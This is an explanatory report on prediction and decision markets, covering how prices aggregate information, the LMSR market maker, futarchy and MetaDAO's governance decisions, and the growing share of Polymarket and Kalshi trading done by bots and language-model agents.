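# AI Trading Agents in Prediction and Decision Markets

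## How does a market price come to carry information?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning, inflation passing 3 percent, or a bank failing. While the outcome is still open, a contract's price can serve as a running estimate of the event's probability. Decision markets use conditional contracts (trades that count only if someone takes a stated action) to forecast an outcome under each available action. A company or government can then compare the forecasts before it acts.

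Trading in these contracts was for decades a small academic and hobbyist activity, but it is now a large business. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) reports that between January 2024 and March 2026 traders exchanged about $28 billion on Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange, and about $24 billion on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. Programs do part of this trading, and some of them now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Judging whether such traders make prices better or worse as forecasts requires knowing how information gets into a price.

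### The one-dollar contract

The simplest contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. The exchange declares the outcome using a source or rule it named beforehand. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract on whether avian flu would reach the United States by a set date. Someone who puts the chance at 30 percent values that contract at 30 cents. Buying it at 20 cents brings an expected profit of 10 cents, and selling it at 45 cents brings an expected profit of 15 cents. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down, which brings the price to the value implied by everything the traders jointly know, including things they would never have told one another. Economists call this information aggregation. The idea goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices gather knowledge no central planner could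 collect.

The prices of several contracts on the same quantity, each with a different threshold, can imply a whole probability distribution. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) examines Kalshi's contracts on the US central bank's interest rate in December 2025. In July 2025, "above 4.00 percent" traded at 40 cents and "above 4.25 percent" at 22 cents. The 18-cent difference implies an 18 percent chance that the rate would end up between 4.00 and 4.25 percent.

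### When the price is not a probability

All this assumes that the price is some sensible average of traders' beliefs. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that it may not be. In his model, traders each have a fixed budget and care only about expected profit, so a trader stakes everything on Yes if the price is below his belief and on No if it is above. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three Yes contracts but only one and a half No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so two-thirds of the money has to be on the No side. A third of the traders therefore have beliefs above the price and two-thirds below, but how far above or below does not affect the price. At a price p, the average belief could lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². That range is 0.25 to 0.75 for a price of 0.50, and narrows to 0.81 to 0.99 for a price of 0.90.

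Manski's result assumes that traders bet their whole budget on the slightest disagreement with the price. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) models risk-averse traders instead. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a trader (logarithmic utility), the amount he bets is proportional to the gap between his belief and the price. The market price then exactly equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With other attitudes to risk, the price differs slightly from this average. Bolder traders pull it toward 0.50, and more cautious ones push it toward 0 or 1. When beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price is typically within one point of the average belief. Manski's range is therefore a real worst case, but reaching it requires unusual betting behavior or sharply divided beliefs. Even when the price equals the average belief,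 its accuracy depends on the accuracy of those beliefs.

Traders may also want insurance. An investor who stands to lose if interest rates stay high might pay more than the odds justify for a contract that pays out in that case. Diercks and colleagues suspect this effect in the older market for interest-rate options. The price then reflects both the probability of the event and a premium for risk.

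Long waits until settlement also distort prices. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a trader who sees a contract at 50 cents and believes it is worth 60. She expects a 20 percent return whether the event settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a bond paying 4 percent a year would return slightly more without the risk. She therefore doesn't make the five-year trade, and the price doesn't reflect what she knows. The incentive to correct a price also depends on the direction of the error. If a contract is worth 20 cents, buying it at 18 returns 11 percent, while betting against it at 22 ties up 78 cents and returns less than 3 percent. For unlikely events, traders therefore correct prices that are too low more readily than prices that are too high. The reverse holds for likely events, so long-dated prices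 drift toward 50 cents.

Estimates of the drift vary widely. An earlier study of 1,787 markets on the defunct exchange Intrade, which Maresca cites, found a drift of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Maresca ran simulated markets with language-model traders and a known true probability, and found only 0.72 points when he lengthened the horizon from four days to two years. Paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi has done since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, removed about 83 percent of the horizon's effect on accuracy. Traders in real long-dated markets also have less information, which may explain part of the larger figure. But language models may follow textbook reasoning about returns more closely than people do, so the smaller figure could be too low.

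### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with one another. A trader called the maker posts an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and another, called the taker, accepts it. The list of waiting offers is the order book. If the best offer to buy is 58 cents and the best offer to sell is 60, the two-cent gap is the spread, which is a cost to the taker of trading immediately. Each Polymarket contract has a Yes token and a No token, one of which will pay a dollar. A bid of 60 cents for Yes can therefore be matched with a bid of 40 cents for No, because together they add up to a dollar.

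An order book needs a crowd. If only three people know anything about a question, and they turn up on different days, they may never trade. An automated market maker solves this by quoting a price to anyone at any time, with an operator standing behind it to cover the losses. The best-known design is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003 and developed further in Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. Let q_i be the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold between them, and let b be a number that the operator picks. Two formulas define the market:

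C(q) = b log( exp(q_1/b) + exp(q_2/b) + … + exp(q_m/b) )

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / ( exp(q_1/b) + exp(q_2/b) + … + exp(q_m/b) )

C is the total that traders have paid in, plus a constant, so a trader pays the change in C that the trade causes. The price of outcome i is p_i, and the prices always add up to one.

In a market with two outcomes and b = 100, both prices start at 0.50 and C is 100 log 2, or about 69.3. A trader who believes that Yes has a 60 percent chance buys Yes until the price reaches 0.60, which takes 100 log(0.6/0.4), or about 40.5 shares. This raises C to about 91.6, so she pays about 22.3 dollars, an average of 55 cents a share. If the event happens, she collects 40.5 dollars and makes a profit of 18.2; otherwise, she loses the 22.3. Given her belief, her expected profit is about two dollars. This is the most she can expect from a single trade, because her expected profit is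 highest when she stops at the price that equals her belief. If she kept buying until the price reached 0.70, she would have an expected loss of around 24 cents.

The reason lies in scoring rules, an older way to pay one expert for an honest probability. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment depends on the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, and honesty maximizes the expected payment. Hanson turned this into a market by letting anyone replace the current forecast if they pay the previous forecaster's score and receive the score for their own. The trader above moved the forecast from 0.50 to 0.60 and earned 100 log(0.60/0.50) when the event happened, which is the same 18.2 dollars. The payments between successive forecasters cancel out, so the amount the operator pays depends only on the first and last forecasts. With m outcomes and equal starting prices,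 the operator pays at most b log m, here 69.3 dollars, however many people trade.

Chen and Pennock call choosing b "more art than science." With b = 1,000, the same move in price would take 405 shares and the operator would risk 693 dollars. With a very small b, a single modest order would move the price sharply. The rule also rewards honesty only when a trader trades once. A trader who expects to trade again may bluff, pushing the price the wrong way to mislead others and then profiting from their mistakes.

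### Why an informed trader needs a counterparty

The operator's subsidy addresses a more basic problem than thin trading. If everyone in a market is rational and nobody needs insurance or enjoys gambling, a trader with private information will find no one to bet against, because offering a bet warns others that the trader may know something they don't. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved this no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They assumed that traders have already shared out their risks as well as they can, agree on how to interpret evidence, and all know that any proposed trade is acceptable to everyone involved. New private information then gives them no reason to trade, even though it leaves them with different beliefs.

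They illustrate the logic with a bet at even odds between two people, Ann and Ben. A signal takes a value from 1 to 5, and the event's chance of happening given each value is 80, 25, 50, 75 and 20 percent, respectively. Ann, who would bet on the event, learns only whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Ben, who would bet against it, learns only whether the signal is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. When the signal is 3, Ann calculates a two-thirds chance and Ben a one-third chance, so both like the bet.

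But Ben would refuse if he saw 1. So if Ann saw {1, 2} and Ben accepted, she could infer a 2, where the event has only a 25 percent chance, and she would refuse. Similarly, Ben must refuse on {4, 5}, since he could infer a 4 from Ann's acceptance. In the actual case, Ann sees {3, 4}, and Ben's willingness rules out the 4. That leaves a 3, where the odds are exactly even, so her expected gain is zero and even the slightest dislike of risk makes her refuse.

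Real markets avoid this problem because some people trade for reasons unrelated to information. Economists call them noise traders, and they include gamblers, fans who back their own team, and people who misjudge the odds. The magazine Asterisk (2026) puts sports betting at roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's volume, so plenty of people there trade for fun. Noise traders lose money on average, and their losses pay informed traders for gathering information. In an LMSR market, the operator's subsidy can also pay informed traders.

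The market maker trades with both groups and quotes prices without knowing which kind of trader is on the other side. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces the standard account to two 1985 models, one by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom and one by Albert Kyle. A small calculation modeled on Glosten and Milgrom shows how it works. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the event starts with a 50 percent chance. One trader in five knows the outcome, and the others buy or sell at random with equal probability. If the event is coming, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, so 60 percent of orders are purchases, compared with 40 percent if it is not. One purchase therefore raises the estimated probability to 60 percent, and one sale lowers it to 40. The market maker breaks even by asking 60 cents and bidding 40, since gains from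 uninformed traders offset losses to informed ones. A second purchase in a row raises the estimate to about 69 percent. If the event is coming, the price has moved toward the truth even though the market maker cannot tell which traders were informed.

In Kyle's model, the market maker sees only the total flow of orders and so cannot tell the informed trader's orders from those of the noise traders. A trader who alone holds some information has good reason to trade on it slowly, in small orders, because each order moves the price against the next. As a result, even when nobody lies, prices reflect the information late.

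### Three kinds of software trader

Software can play any of these parts. What matters for the price is where the software's trading rule comes from.

A fixed-rule algorithm follows a rule written by a programmer, such as buying Yes and No together whenever the pair costs less than a dollar, or keeping an offer on each side of the last price. According to Aldridge, such programs had taken over market making on most stock exchanges by the late 2000s. The rule can be very crude. In a 1993 experiment that Aldridge recounts, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let programs bid at random, forbidding only trades at a loss. These "zero-intelligence" traders captured nearly as much of the available gains from trade as people did. The result is evidence about matching buyers with sellers who already know what a good is worth to them, which is an easier task than pooling scattered information about an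 uncertain event.

A reinforcement learner finds its rule by trial and error. In Q-learning, a simple and common version, the program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can distinguish (the last price, for instance) and a column for each action (buy, sell, wait). Each cell holds an estimate Q of the profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After acting, the program updates the cell:

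new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just made + γ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to later profit. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but it occasionally tries one at random in case the table is wrong. The programmer gives it no theory of prices or rivals.

A language-model agent can trade without first being trained in the market. A prompt describes the contract, the current prices and the agent's holdings, the model replies with an order, and ordinary code sends the order to the exchange. In Maresca's simulation, only the prompt set an agent's tolerance for risk, which was high for half of the agents and medium for the other half. Unlike an agent that trades from a table of Q-values, a language-model agent can use a news story or the fine print of a contract. The drawback is that nobody wrote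 down its trading rule, and Maresca warns that an agent given a risk preference in a prompt may not behave as a person with that preference would.

### Measuring the quality of a price

Calibration is one of four measures that recur in research on these markets. It compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen, so about 70 percent of contracts priced at 70 cents should pay out. It is a weak test on its own, because a forecaster who always quotes the long-run average passes it without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

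The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.50 always scores 0.25. Log error is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the LMSR, a trader's profit is b times the reduction in log error that her trade produced.

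Price informativeness is the share of the uncertainty about the true value that an observer can remove by seeing prices or order flow. It is often expressed as the proportional reduction in variance. In the market-maker example, one order cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.24, removing 4 percent of the uncertainty. Unlike the scores, this measure requires a model or an experiment in which the researcher knows what there was to find out.

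### How accurate have the prices been?

In older data, market prices predicted elections well. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, prices were closer to the result than polls were in 74 percent of 964 comparisons across five US presidential elections.

For economic data, the best recent evidence comes from Diercks and colleagues, who compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with the usual benchmarks. Kalshi was slightly more accurate on headline consumer inflation, where its median forecast missed by an average of 0.063 percentage points, against 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. On core inflation and unemployment the two were about equal. By the day of each interest-rate meeting, the outcome Kalshi rated most likely was always the correct one, while the older futures market was wrong once, in September 2024. Kalshi's probability distributions were fairly well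 calibrated, but they somewhat overstated the odds of high inflation and high unemployment, as one would expect if traders were buying contracts as insurance.

Polymarket is larger and more varied. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades there. Contracts bought below 10 cents paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and contracts bought at 90 cents or more paid out 0.82 points more often. These errors are small, but even a small error on a cheap contract is a large share of the stake. Buyers of these longshots lost 19 cents per dollar, though the margin of error includes zero. With each event weighted equally, longshot buyers gained 4 percent. The losses appeared under both of the paper's main averaging methods in politics, but not in sports.

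Mancino and colleagues studied 679 of Polymarket's biggest markets and found 76 percent of them "well-calibrated" a week before the end, meaning that the price was within 25 points of the final outcome of 0 or 1. This isn't the usual meaning of calibration, since a fair coin correctly priced at 0.50 would fail the test. Their figures imply that prices across all 679 markets were on average about 0.16 from the outcome a week ahead and 0.09 a day ahead. Prices got closer to the outcome as the date approached, but the figures don't show how much of the remaining distance was avoidable.

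Higher trading volume does not reliably make a market more accurate. Asterisk's analysis of 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on questions of some public use found that higher volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. Its author runs a company that sells AI forecasts. Thinly traded markets can still be badly wrong. Kalshi's weekly contracts on Covid in 2021 drew about $8,000 each, and one of them gave a 3 percent chance that German cases would pass 35,000, a week before the Omicron variant pushed them past that number.

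## How would market prices guide decisions, and who has tried it?

A market price on German Covid cases can alert a health minister to a problem, but to decide whether to close schools, the minister needs two forecasts, one with schools closed and one with them open. Decision markets can provide both. Hanson, who designed the LMSR, proposed the most ambitious plan for using these markets. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) describes a form of government that he named futarchy.

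### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

Under futarchy, voters would elect representatives to define national welfare and oversee its measurement, but they would no longer choose policies. Traders would bet on what measured welfare would be with and without a proposed policy. If prices implied clearly higher welfare with the policy, it would become law.

Hanson assumes that democracies go wrong mostly because they fail to gather information that somebody has, that speculative markets gather information better than any other known institution, and that people can tell afterward whether a nation has done well, which is necessary to settle the contracts. The first assumption is the easiest to doubt, because a government may know that a subsidy is wasteful and keep it to please a powerful group. Hanson answers that futarchy could still be worth having if it made such problems no worse. A country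 that has to appease groups strong enough to overthrow the government could do so by giving the outcomes they favor more weight in the welfare measure.

Hanson's simplest measure of welfare is an average of the square root of GDP over all future years, discounted at a few percent a year. Legislators could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness, and could give violations of basic rights a large negative weight. They could also have independent commissions rank the beauty of city centers, because traders can bet on a noisy measure as long as it isn't biased. A policy can raise the measured number without making anyone better off, and traders would still approve it, so Hanson would bar the markets from approving any policy that substantially changes how agencies measure welfare.

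### One proposal, from listing to refund

Suppose someone proposes to privatize a country's ports. Under Hanson's illustrative rules, she pays a $100,000 fee and chooses a short window for the decision. If the proposal passes, she receives ten times the fee. An agency will later publish welfare, W, as a number between 0 and 1.

A trader brings $100 to a bank. The bank gives him 100 tickets that each pay $1 if the proposal passes, and 100 that each pay $1 if it fails. The bank takes no risk, since exactly one set will pay. Pass tickets now serve as the currency of one market and fail tickets as the currency of another. In the pass market, people use them to buy a contract that pays W dollars if the proposal passes. (The bank makes these contracts too, by splitting a pass ticket into one piece that pays W and another that pays 1 − W.)

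The trader thinks that W would be 0.60 with private ports, and the contract costs half a pass ticket. He spends all his pass tickets on 200 contracts and keeps his fail tickets. If the proposal fails, the contracts are worthless, but the fail tickets refund his $100. If it passes, the fail tickets are worthless, and his contracts pay $120 if the agency eventually announces 0.60, or $90 if it announces 0.45. He gains or loses money only if the ports go private, so he needs no opinion on whether they will. An exchange can reach the same result by recording ordinary trades and voiding them if the condition fails.

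Suppose the contract's price averages 0.56 in the pass market and 0.50 in the fail market for two consecutive weeks, with a one-cent spread in each market. Hanson's sample rule requires a gap of at least twice the spreads in both weeks, so six cents is enough. Another market, which trades on welfare as the legislature will define it a year later, can still veto the law if its price is clearly lower with the policy than without it. Traders in that market can bet that legislators will correct a flaw in the current formula, such as counting cargo but ignoring oil spills.

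The winning contracts may take decades to settle, so Hanson would pay winners in an asset that earns a return while they wait, such as index-fund shares. No trader could detect one stadium's effect on national welfare, so for small decisions like this he proposes nesting markets. Traders would first approve a general policy on stadiums, and under that policy other markets, on regional welfare or on a stadium's profits, would judge each project. Neither remedy addresses the risk that a conditional price reflects the circumstances in which a policy passes rather than the policy's effect.

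### Advice, company forecasts and news

Hanson, writing as an engineer, argued that a concept with a five percent chance of success is worth pursuing if success would be worth thirty times the investment. He wanted companies to try the idea first, then government agencies. A company could run two markets in its own stock, one where trades count only if the chief executive leaves by the end of the quarter and one where they count only if the executive stays. The board would have to dismiss the executive if the best offer to buy in the first market were above the best offer to sell in the second for 90 percent of the quarter's last week. A central bank could run three markets each week, for raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them alone. Each would forecast the value of a formula combining growth, unemployment and inflation over the next forty quarters.

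Most decision markets have only given advice, and some did so unintentionally. In 1996, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets implied a vote share for each possible Republican nominee against Bill Clinton. Hanson reads those prices as showing that some other candidate always looked stronger than Bob Dole, whom the party nominated. Hanson also helped design the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the Pentagon's research agency that would have forecast trends in the Middle East under different US policies. The government cancelled it in July 2003 after critics labeled it "terrorism futures." In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls that some defenders insisted forecasts needed real money behind them, and says an experiment he ran at the time proved them wrong. If so, an organization can avoid much of the moral objection, and most of the gambling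 law, by rewarding traders with play money and prestige.

The best-known company trial took place at Hewlett-Packard, where a market on printer sales beat the official forecast six times out of eight, though eight forecasts are too few to establish much. The drug maker Eli Lilly tried a market on drug candidates, and Google has run internal markets on its own projects. Dan Schwarz, who writes in Asterisk, built Google's current one in 2020. Most companies that tried such markets later dropped them, and poor accuracy is probably not the main reason. A manager who has promised a product by June gains little from a market price that shows the whole office a 20 percent chance of meeting that date. The manager can also ignore the price, because no decision depends on it. Hanson saw something similar in governments, which often consult academic experts to justify a policy they have already chosen.

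Other people read prices that gamblers have produced. The publisher of the Wall Street Journal has a deal with Polymarket, which Techdirt criticizes on its *prediction markets* page. The writer Packy McCormick automated a whole news program, described in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance has a Future!* (2024). Polymarket supplied the odds, AI tools found the context and wrote the script, and a synthetic copy of McCormick's voice read it out. It is unclear how often such readers change a decision because of a price. Schwarz finds it "entirely conceivable" that only the bettors use these markets.

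### MetaDAO

The largest working trial of futarchy is in the governance of cryptocurrency projects. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its money and many of its rules in programs on a blockchain. People who hold its tokens usually decide by voting, one vote per token, but few of them vote. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a survey of 21 DAOs, in 17 of which fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled a majority of the votes. MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, replaces the vote with a pair of markets.

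For each proposal, a trader deposits either digital dollars or MetaDAO's token, META, and receives a pass version and a fail version of whatever she deposited. Pass tokens trade for pass dollars, and fail tokens for fail dollars. When trading ends, a program compares the average prices in the two markets, according to an audit by the security firm Neodyme. If the pass price is higher by a set margin (3 percent in an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*), the program carries out the proposal. Traders can redeem only the versions that match the outcome.

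The average weights each price by how long it lasted. Over the default window of three days, someone who pushed the pass price from $5 to $6 for the final hour would raise the average by only about 1.4 cents. According to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*, a cap also limits how fast the recorded price can move, so the average would rise by even less. Proposers must supply a minimum amount of money for traders to trade against, which discourages frivolous proposals.

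This differs greatly from Hanson's plan because nobody votes on values. Instead, the token's own price is the measure of welfare. Strnad argues that the right choice for a DAO with economic aims is arguably the one that maximizes that price. Using the price also makes settlement quick, because the winning versions turn into ordinary tokens after three days, without waiting for an agency to publish W. But the traders are forecasting what other traders will pay, and no independent measurement shows whether they were right about the policy.

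MetaDAO's disclosures in Blockworks' *Token Transparency* describe some of the decisions its markets have made. In March 2024 the markets approved destroying 970,000 of the treasury's tokens, nearly all of the 990,000 it had held at launch. They later approved a budget of up to $240,000 a month for the company that develops the software, and they approved hiring Hanson as an adviser for 0.1 percent of the token supply. Token sales that the markets approved between February 2024 and October 2025 raised about $13.7 million. The most contentious of MetaDAO's first 15 or so decisions concerned one buyer's attempt to purchase a large block of tokens from the treasury.

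A similar dispute in October 2025 involved much more money. Two venture capital firms offered $6 million for tokens at a discount of about 30 percent, and the proposal failed after more than $878,800 of trading. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* quotes a message from Jon Charbonneau, a co-founder of one of the firms, conceding that the discount was too big. The same month, the markets approved a different sale that brought in $10 million. Existing holders do seem to have got a better deal, but this was an easy case. Selling tokens far below the market price takes value from everyone who already owns them, so an ordinary vote might well have rejected the offer too.

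By 2026 MetaDAO had become mainly a place for other projects to raise money. Alea Research's *MetaDAO* describes how a team sells tokens to the public over four days, after which its treasury and intellectual property come under market control. The team can spend a monthly budget freely, but it can spend more or create new tokens only if traders in a decision market expect the step to raise the token's price.

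### Two contested decisions

Ranger Finance, a trading platform, raised $8 million this way in January 2026, and its token soon fell below the sale price. Some holders wanted to spend $2 million of the treasury on buying tokens back. SolanaFloor's *RNGR Buyback Proposal Sparks Debate Ownership Coins* quoted critics who called this "exit liquidity" for disappointed investors. On March 3, a group of holders proposed liquidating the entire treasury and alleged that Ranger had misstated its 2025 revenue to attract buyers. The proposal passed after three days of trading. SolanaFloor reported that $5.04 million came out of the treasury and the trading pool to be returned to holders.

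Supporters thought investors were getting their money back from a team that had misled them, while opponents thought impatient traders were killing a young company. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that co-founder Barrett Williams announced in May that Ranger was closing with employees and suppliers unpaid. Williams blamed the liquidation in large part, along with the hack of a partner platform. Both sides may be partly right, since a token's price reflects what holders receive but not what the company owes its staff. No one can check the forecast, because the token's value if the treasury had stayed intact can't be observed.

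In June 2026 traders approved a buyout of ZKFG, an older token from a project called Zinc. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026) reports closing prices of $0.1614 in the pass market and $0.1545 in the fail market, a gap of about 4.5 percent. Trading reached $647,450, more than the $450,000 to $585,000 that the buyout was expected to cost. The gap is hard to read as outsiders' estimate of what the deal was worth, because the group behind the proposal held about 65 percent of the tokens in circulation and both prices were above the 15 cents that holders would receive for each token. An earlier version of the buyout had passed that month but never took effect, partly because its code was invalid.

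People also keep some control over these systems. In material published by Blockworks, MetaDAO says that every decision goes through the markets, but it also discloses that a small committee, with members from the contractor, can cancel proposals and change the software. MetaDAO calls this power a backstop and plans to give it up. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that some human review of this kind is unavoidable when a token's price is the measure, because a proposer can write terms that raise the pass price without creating matching value.

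MetaDAO has grown but does not yet support itself financially. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* says MetaDAO's equity rose from under $4 million to just over $16.5 million in the last three months of 2025, but an income statement in its 2026 disclosures shows a net loss of about $2.3 million. The Solana projects Jito and Drift have also tried its markets, though they kept their ordinary voting pages. In Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*, one founder admitted to underestimating how hard futarchy would be for people to learn.

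### AI agents as the traders

Few decisions will attract $650,000 of trading. Suppose a sponsor puts up $50 to run an LMSR market on a yes-or-no question, which sets the liquidity parameter b at about 72. A trader who can correctly move the price from 0.50 to 0.60 then expects to earn about $1.45, which is too little to pay for an afternoon of an analyst's time.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thinks AI models would trade in prediction markets even when the subsidy is small. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024), he wrote that they will work for less than a dollar an hour, so with a $50 subsidy "thousands of AIs will easily swarm all over the question." The reward for any one answer is tiny, but whoever builds a good forecasting agent can use it on a huge number of questions. The agents could still lose money as a group, because if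 a thousand of them each spend ten cents on research, they spend $100 competing for a $50 subsidy.

Buterin's broader name for this is info finance. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him as saying that the designer starts with a fact people want to know and builds a market to elicit it. He has in mind markets with as little as $10 of volume, according to DailyCoin's *Vitalik Buterin Challenges Prediction Markets to Join “Info Finance”*. He compares the market to an engine that needs a steering wheel from outside it, which is close to Hanson's split between beliefs and values. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, imagines software placing very small bets on behalf of millions of people, based on each person's views. In the version that Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on AI and prediction markets* (2024) quotes, other language models would read the media and bet alongside them.

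Seer's *AI Markets* describes a small decision market in which all the traders are AI agents. A social network wants to show a user a post she'll like. AI agents suggest posts, each with less than a cent of trading money attached, and other agents bet on whether she would like each one. The network shows her the post with the highest price and cancels the other markets. Her reaction settles the remaining one. The design is the same as in Hanson's port proposal, but the bets settle in seconds instead of decades.

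The forum essay *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* builds on Hanson and Buterin to argue that AI traders could supply what these markets lack. One attraction is that a company could let an agent trade on its confidential sales records, and outsiders would see the price move without seeing the records. Supporters also expect agents to respond sensibly to news and not to gamble for fun, though this is an assumption about future models. Even if it holds, a market without gamblers needs a sponsor to pay its informed traders.

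### Why not just ask the forecasters?

If AI models forecast well, a sponsor could ask ten of them the question and average their answers. This takes minutes and needs no exchange, and there is no price for anyone to manipulate for profit. Strnad begins from an eighteenth-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet about pooling judgments. If voters judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of voters grows. Models trained on much the same text are not independent, so pooling their answers would help less than the theorem suggests, but the same overlap would also weaken a market made up of them.

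The main argument for a market is that it can draw information from people the sponsor doesn't know to ask. Hanson writes in *Futarchy* that speculative markets in effect "offer to pay anyone who sees a bias" in the price to come and correct it. His paper on the subject describes Disgruntled Jones, a junior employee who believes that the chief executive is ruining the company. If Jones has never written this down, no language model can have read it. He would keep quiet in a meeting, but he might trade if the exchange kept his name secret. He also wouldn't need to be articulate or have the right degree, an advantage that *Policy Markets* stresses. An AI agent with access to confidential records is in much the same position as Jones.

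Markets also pay for information differently. Someone who queries ten models that have read the same news story pays for all ten answers. In an LMSR market, the first agent to trade on the story moves the price and earns the profit, leaving nothing for the other nine to correct.

How much this matters depends on the question. Most of what anyone can know about next month's inflation is public, so an average of good forecasts may capture nearly all of it for less money than a market would. But a company's engineers know more than any outsider about whether a product will ship on time, although their employer may forbid them to trade. A sponsor can also combine the two methods by opening an LMSR market at the models' average forecast. If nobody trades, the sponsor keeps the average and the subsidy, and if Jones does trade, he earns money only by improving on that average.

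## How much do AI agents trade in these markets, and how good are they?

Software places most of the trades on Polymarket. Nobody has measured how much of that software runs on a language model, and outsiders can't count automated accounts on Kalshi.

### Counting the machines

Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see when each trade was made and by which wallet (an account with a public address but no name attached). *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the data company Bitquery, gives the fullest count, covering 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million wallets between September 2025 and mid-August 2026. Bitquery counts a wallet as machine-run if, in any month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 12,685 wallets, about one in 200, met this test, but they made 63 percent of the trades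 and accounted for 28 percent of the money traded. In August 2026, trades with a machine-run wallet on at least one side made up 49 percent of the money traded, up from about a quarter a year earlier.

One of these accounts, swisstony, made 5.7 million trades in about 188,000 markets. The median user in a Pew Research Center sample of 11,989 accounts made 46 trades in six weeks.

Bots account for a larger share of trading when settlement is near. Bitquery attributed to them 55 percent of the money traded in the last 15 minutes before settlement, but only 16 percent of the money traded more than a week ahead. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), which identified bots mainly by number of trades, found a similar pattern in contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall. Bots accounted for 55 to 62 percent of volume in 5- and 15-minute contracts and 31 percent in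 those lasting four hours or more. A government or company making a decision would usually need forecasts over weeks or months, and people still seem to do most of the trading that far ahead.

These tests miss some automated traders and mistake some people for machines. A language-model agent that checks a contract twice a day looks like a person. Bitquery's looser test, which also counts orders that fill while their owner sleeps, raises the machines' share of the money from 28 to 44 percent. Armani notes that some apps let people bet with one tap in a chat window, which produces rapid, small trades that look automated. ChainCatcher adds that people send money through bots that copy other traders.

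Researchers can't do the same count on Kalshi because, as Mancino and colleagues point out, its public trade data have no user identifiers. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, reports that hedge funds are testing models on the exchange. But the 4,124% figure covers institutions whether or not they use AI, and an economist she cites thinks most of the growth comes from parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. There seems to be no published count for Manifold, where people trade with play money. So there is no good estimate of language models' share of trading on any of the three exchanges.

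### Agents for customers

Products that let ordinary customers use an agent are easier to find than figures on their use. In September 2026 the investing app Public began offering agents that trade Kalshi contracts. According to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the customer describes a strategy to a language-model chatbot, which turns it into fixed rules. Once the customer approves the rules, ordinary code rather than the language model makes the trades, and the agent can't trade outside the rules.

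The same month, Robinhood made agents available to millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). That could mean a huge number of AI traders, but the number of users with access doesn't show how many will let an agent bet on events.

Polystrat, an agent that launched on the Olas network in February 2026, trades on Polymarket around the clock for users who describe their strategy in plain English. *The Price Machine* reports that Polystrat made just over 4,200 trades in its first month, that 37 percent of the agents were in profit, and that single trades returned up to 376 percent. At the average rate Bitquery reports, Polymarket handles 4,200 trades in about 80 seconds. The 376 percent figure is uninformative without the losing trades, because any contract bought at 21 cents that pays out $1 returns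 that much.

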